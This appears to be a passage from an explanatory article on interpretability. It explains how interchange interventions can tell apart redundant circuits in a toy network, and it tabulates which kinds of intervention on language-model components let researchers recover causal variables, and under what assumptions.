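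Suppose we test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output is still right. The circuits containing only $A$, only $B$, and both all pass. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the one with both, but it doesn't help us choose between $A$ and $B$, because they play identical roles in the network.

Now suppose we also set single components of the full network to chosen values and use each circuit to predict the result. Edits to components outside a circuit don't change its prediction.

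| Input | Edit | Full network | Only $A$ | Only $B$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components is right every time. Setting $A$ to 1 on the input 0 is an interchange intervention, since 1 is the value $A$ takes on the input 1. Interchange interventions therefore have an advantage over the usual test of a circuit's faithfulness. Preferring small circuits would have given us the wrong answer here.

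The example succeeds partly because it has far fewer candidates than the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues. All four possible circuits (the fourth is empty) use the network's own components as variables, so there is no need to decide how to divide the activations into variables.

Editing one component at a time may also not be enough. Suppose a network copies its input to three components and outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. Changing any single component doesn't change the output, so a researcher who made only such edits could not distinguish this network from one in which the signal bypasses all three components. Changing two at once would change the output only in the first network.

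GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing every pair is feasible, but larger groups soon become too numerous to test. In a large network, the components that can replace one another may also vary with the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats finding the right set of interventions as an open problem.

### What a researcher can do with a language model

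Researchers can usually make the edits. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, describes using distributed alignment search to locate variables, and *Parasite Features* (2026) describes swaps through learned invertible maps.

Making an edit is much easier than knowing whether it is the kind of intervention a theorem requires. If the theorem concerns shifts of activations or hard edits to neurons, we can be sure that we made the right intervention, but we may doubt whether the theorem's assumptions hold. If it concerns interventions on latent variables, we again need at least part of the alignment map to know that we made the right one.

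| Interventions | Added assumptions | What we can recover | Can we do this in a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible edits to a layer | The map to the output is linear | The directions that affect the output, with the variables up to any invertible remixing | Yes, and where the map is linear we can simply read the weights |
| Perfect interventions on each latent separately | Invertible mixing, plus conditions on the latents or the number of interventions | Each latent, up to order and rescaling | Only if we already have the right alignment map |
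| Perfect interventions on groups of latents, observed in pairs | Continuous latents, smooth invertible mixing, no accidental independences | Blocks of latents and the arrows between them | We can patch whole heads or positions but don't know whether they hold whole latents |
| Shifts of every candidate cause, with one target | A linear system with normal noise, in which the target doesn't influence the candidates | One cause, up to scale | Yes, but linearity is realistic only for small shifts around one input |
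| The same shifts in a nonlinear system | Additive noise, and an exact reduction exists | One cause, up to scale and an added constant | We can make the shifts but don't know whether an exact reduction exists |
| Hard edits to neurons, or ordinary runs alone | Neurons influence one another through a few factors, each with its own anchors | The factors, up to order and a separate transformation of each | We can make the edits, but densely connected layers don't fit the assumptions well |
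| Edits to single components with redundant pathways | A short list of candidate circuits | The right circuit, in the example with two pathways | Yes, though some kinds of redundancy require editing several components at once |
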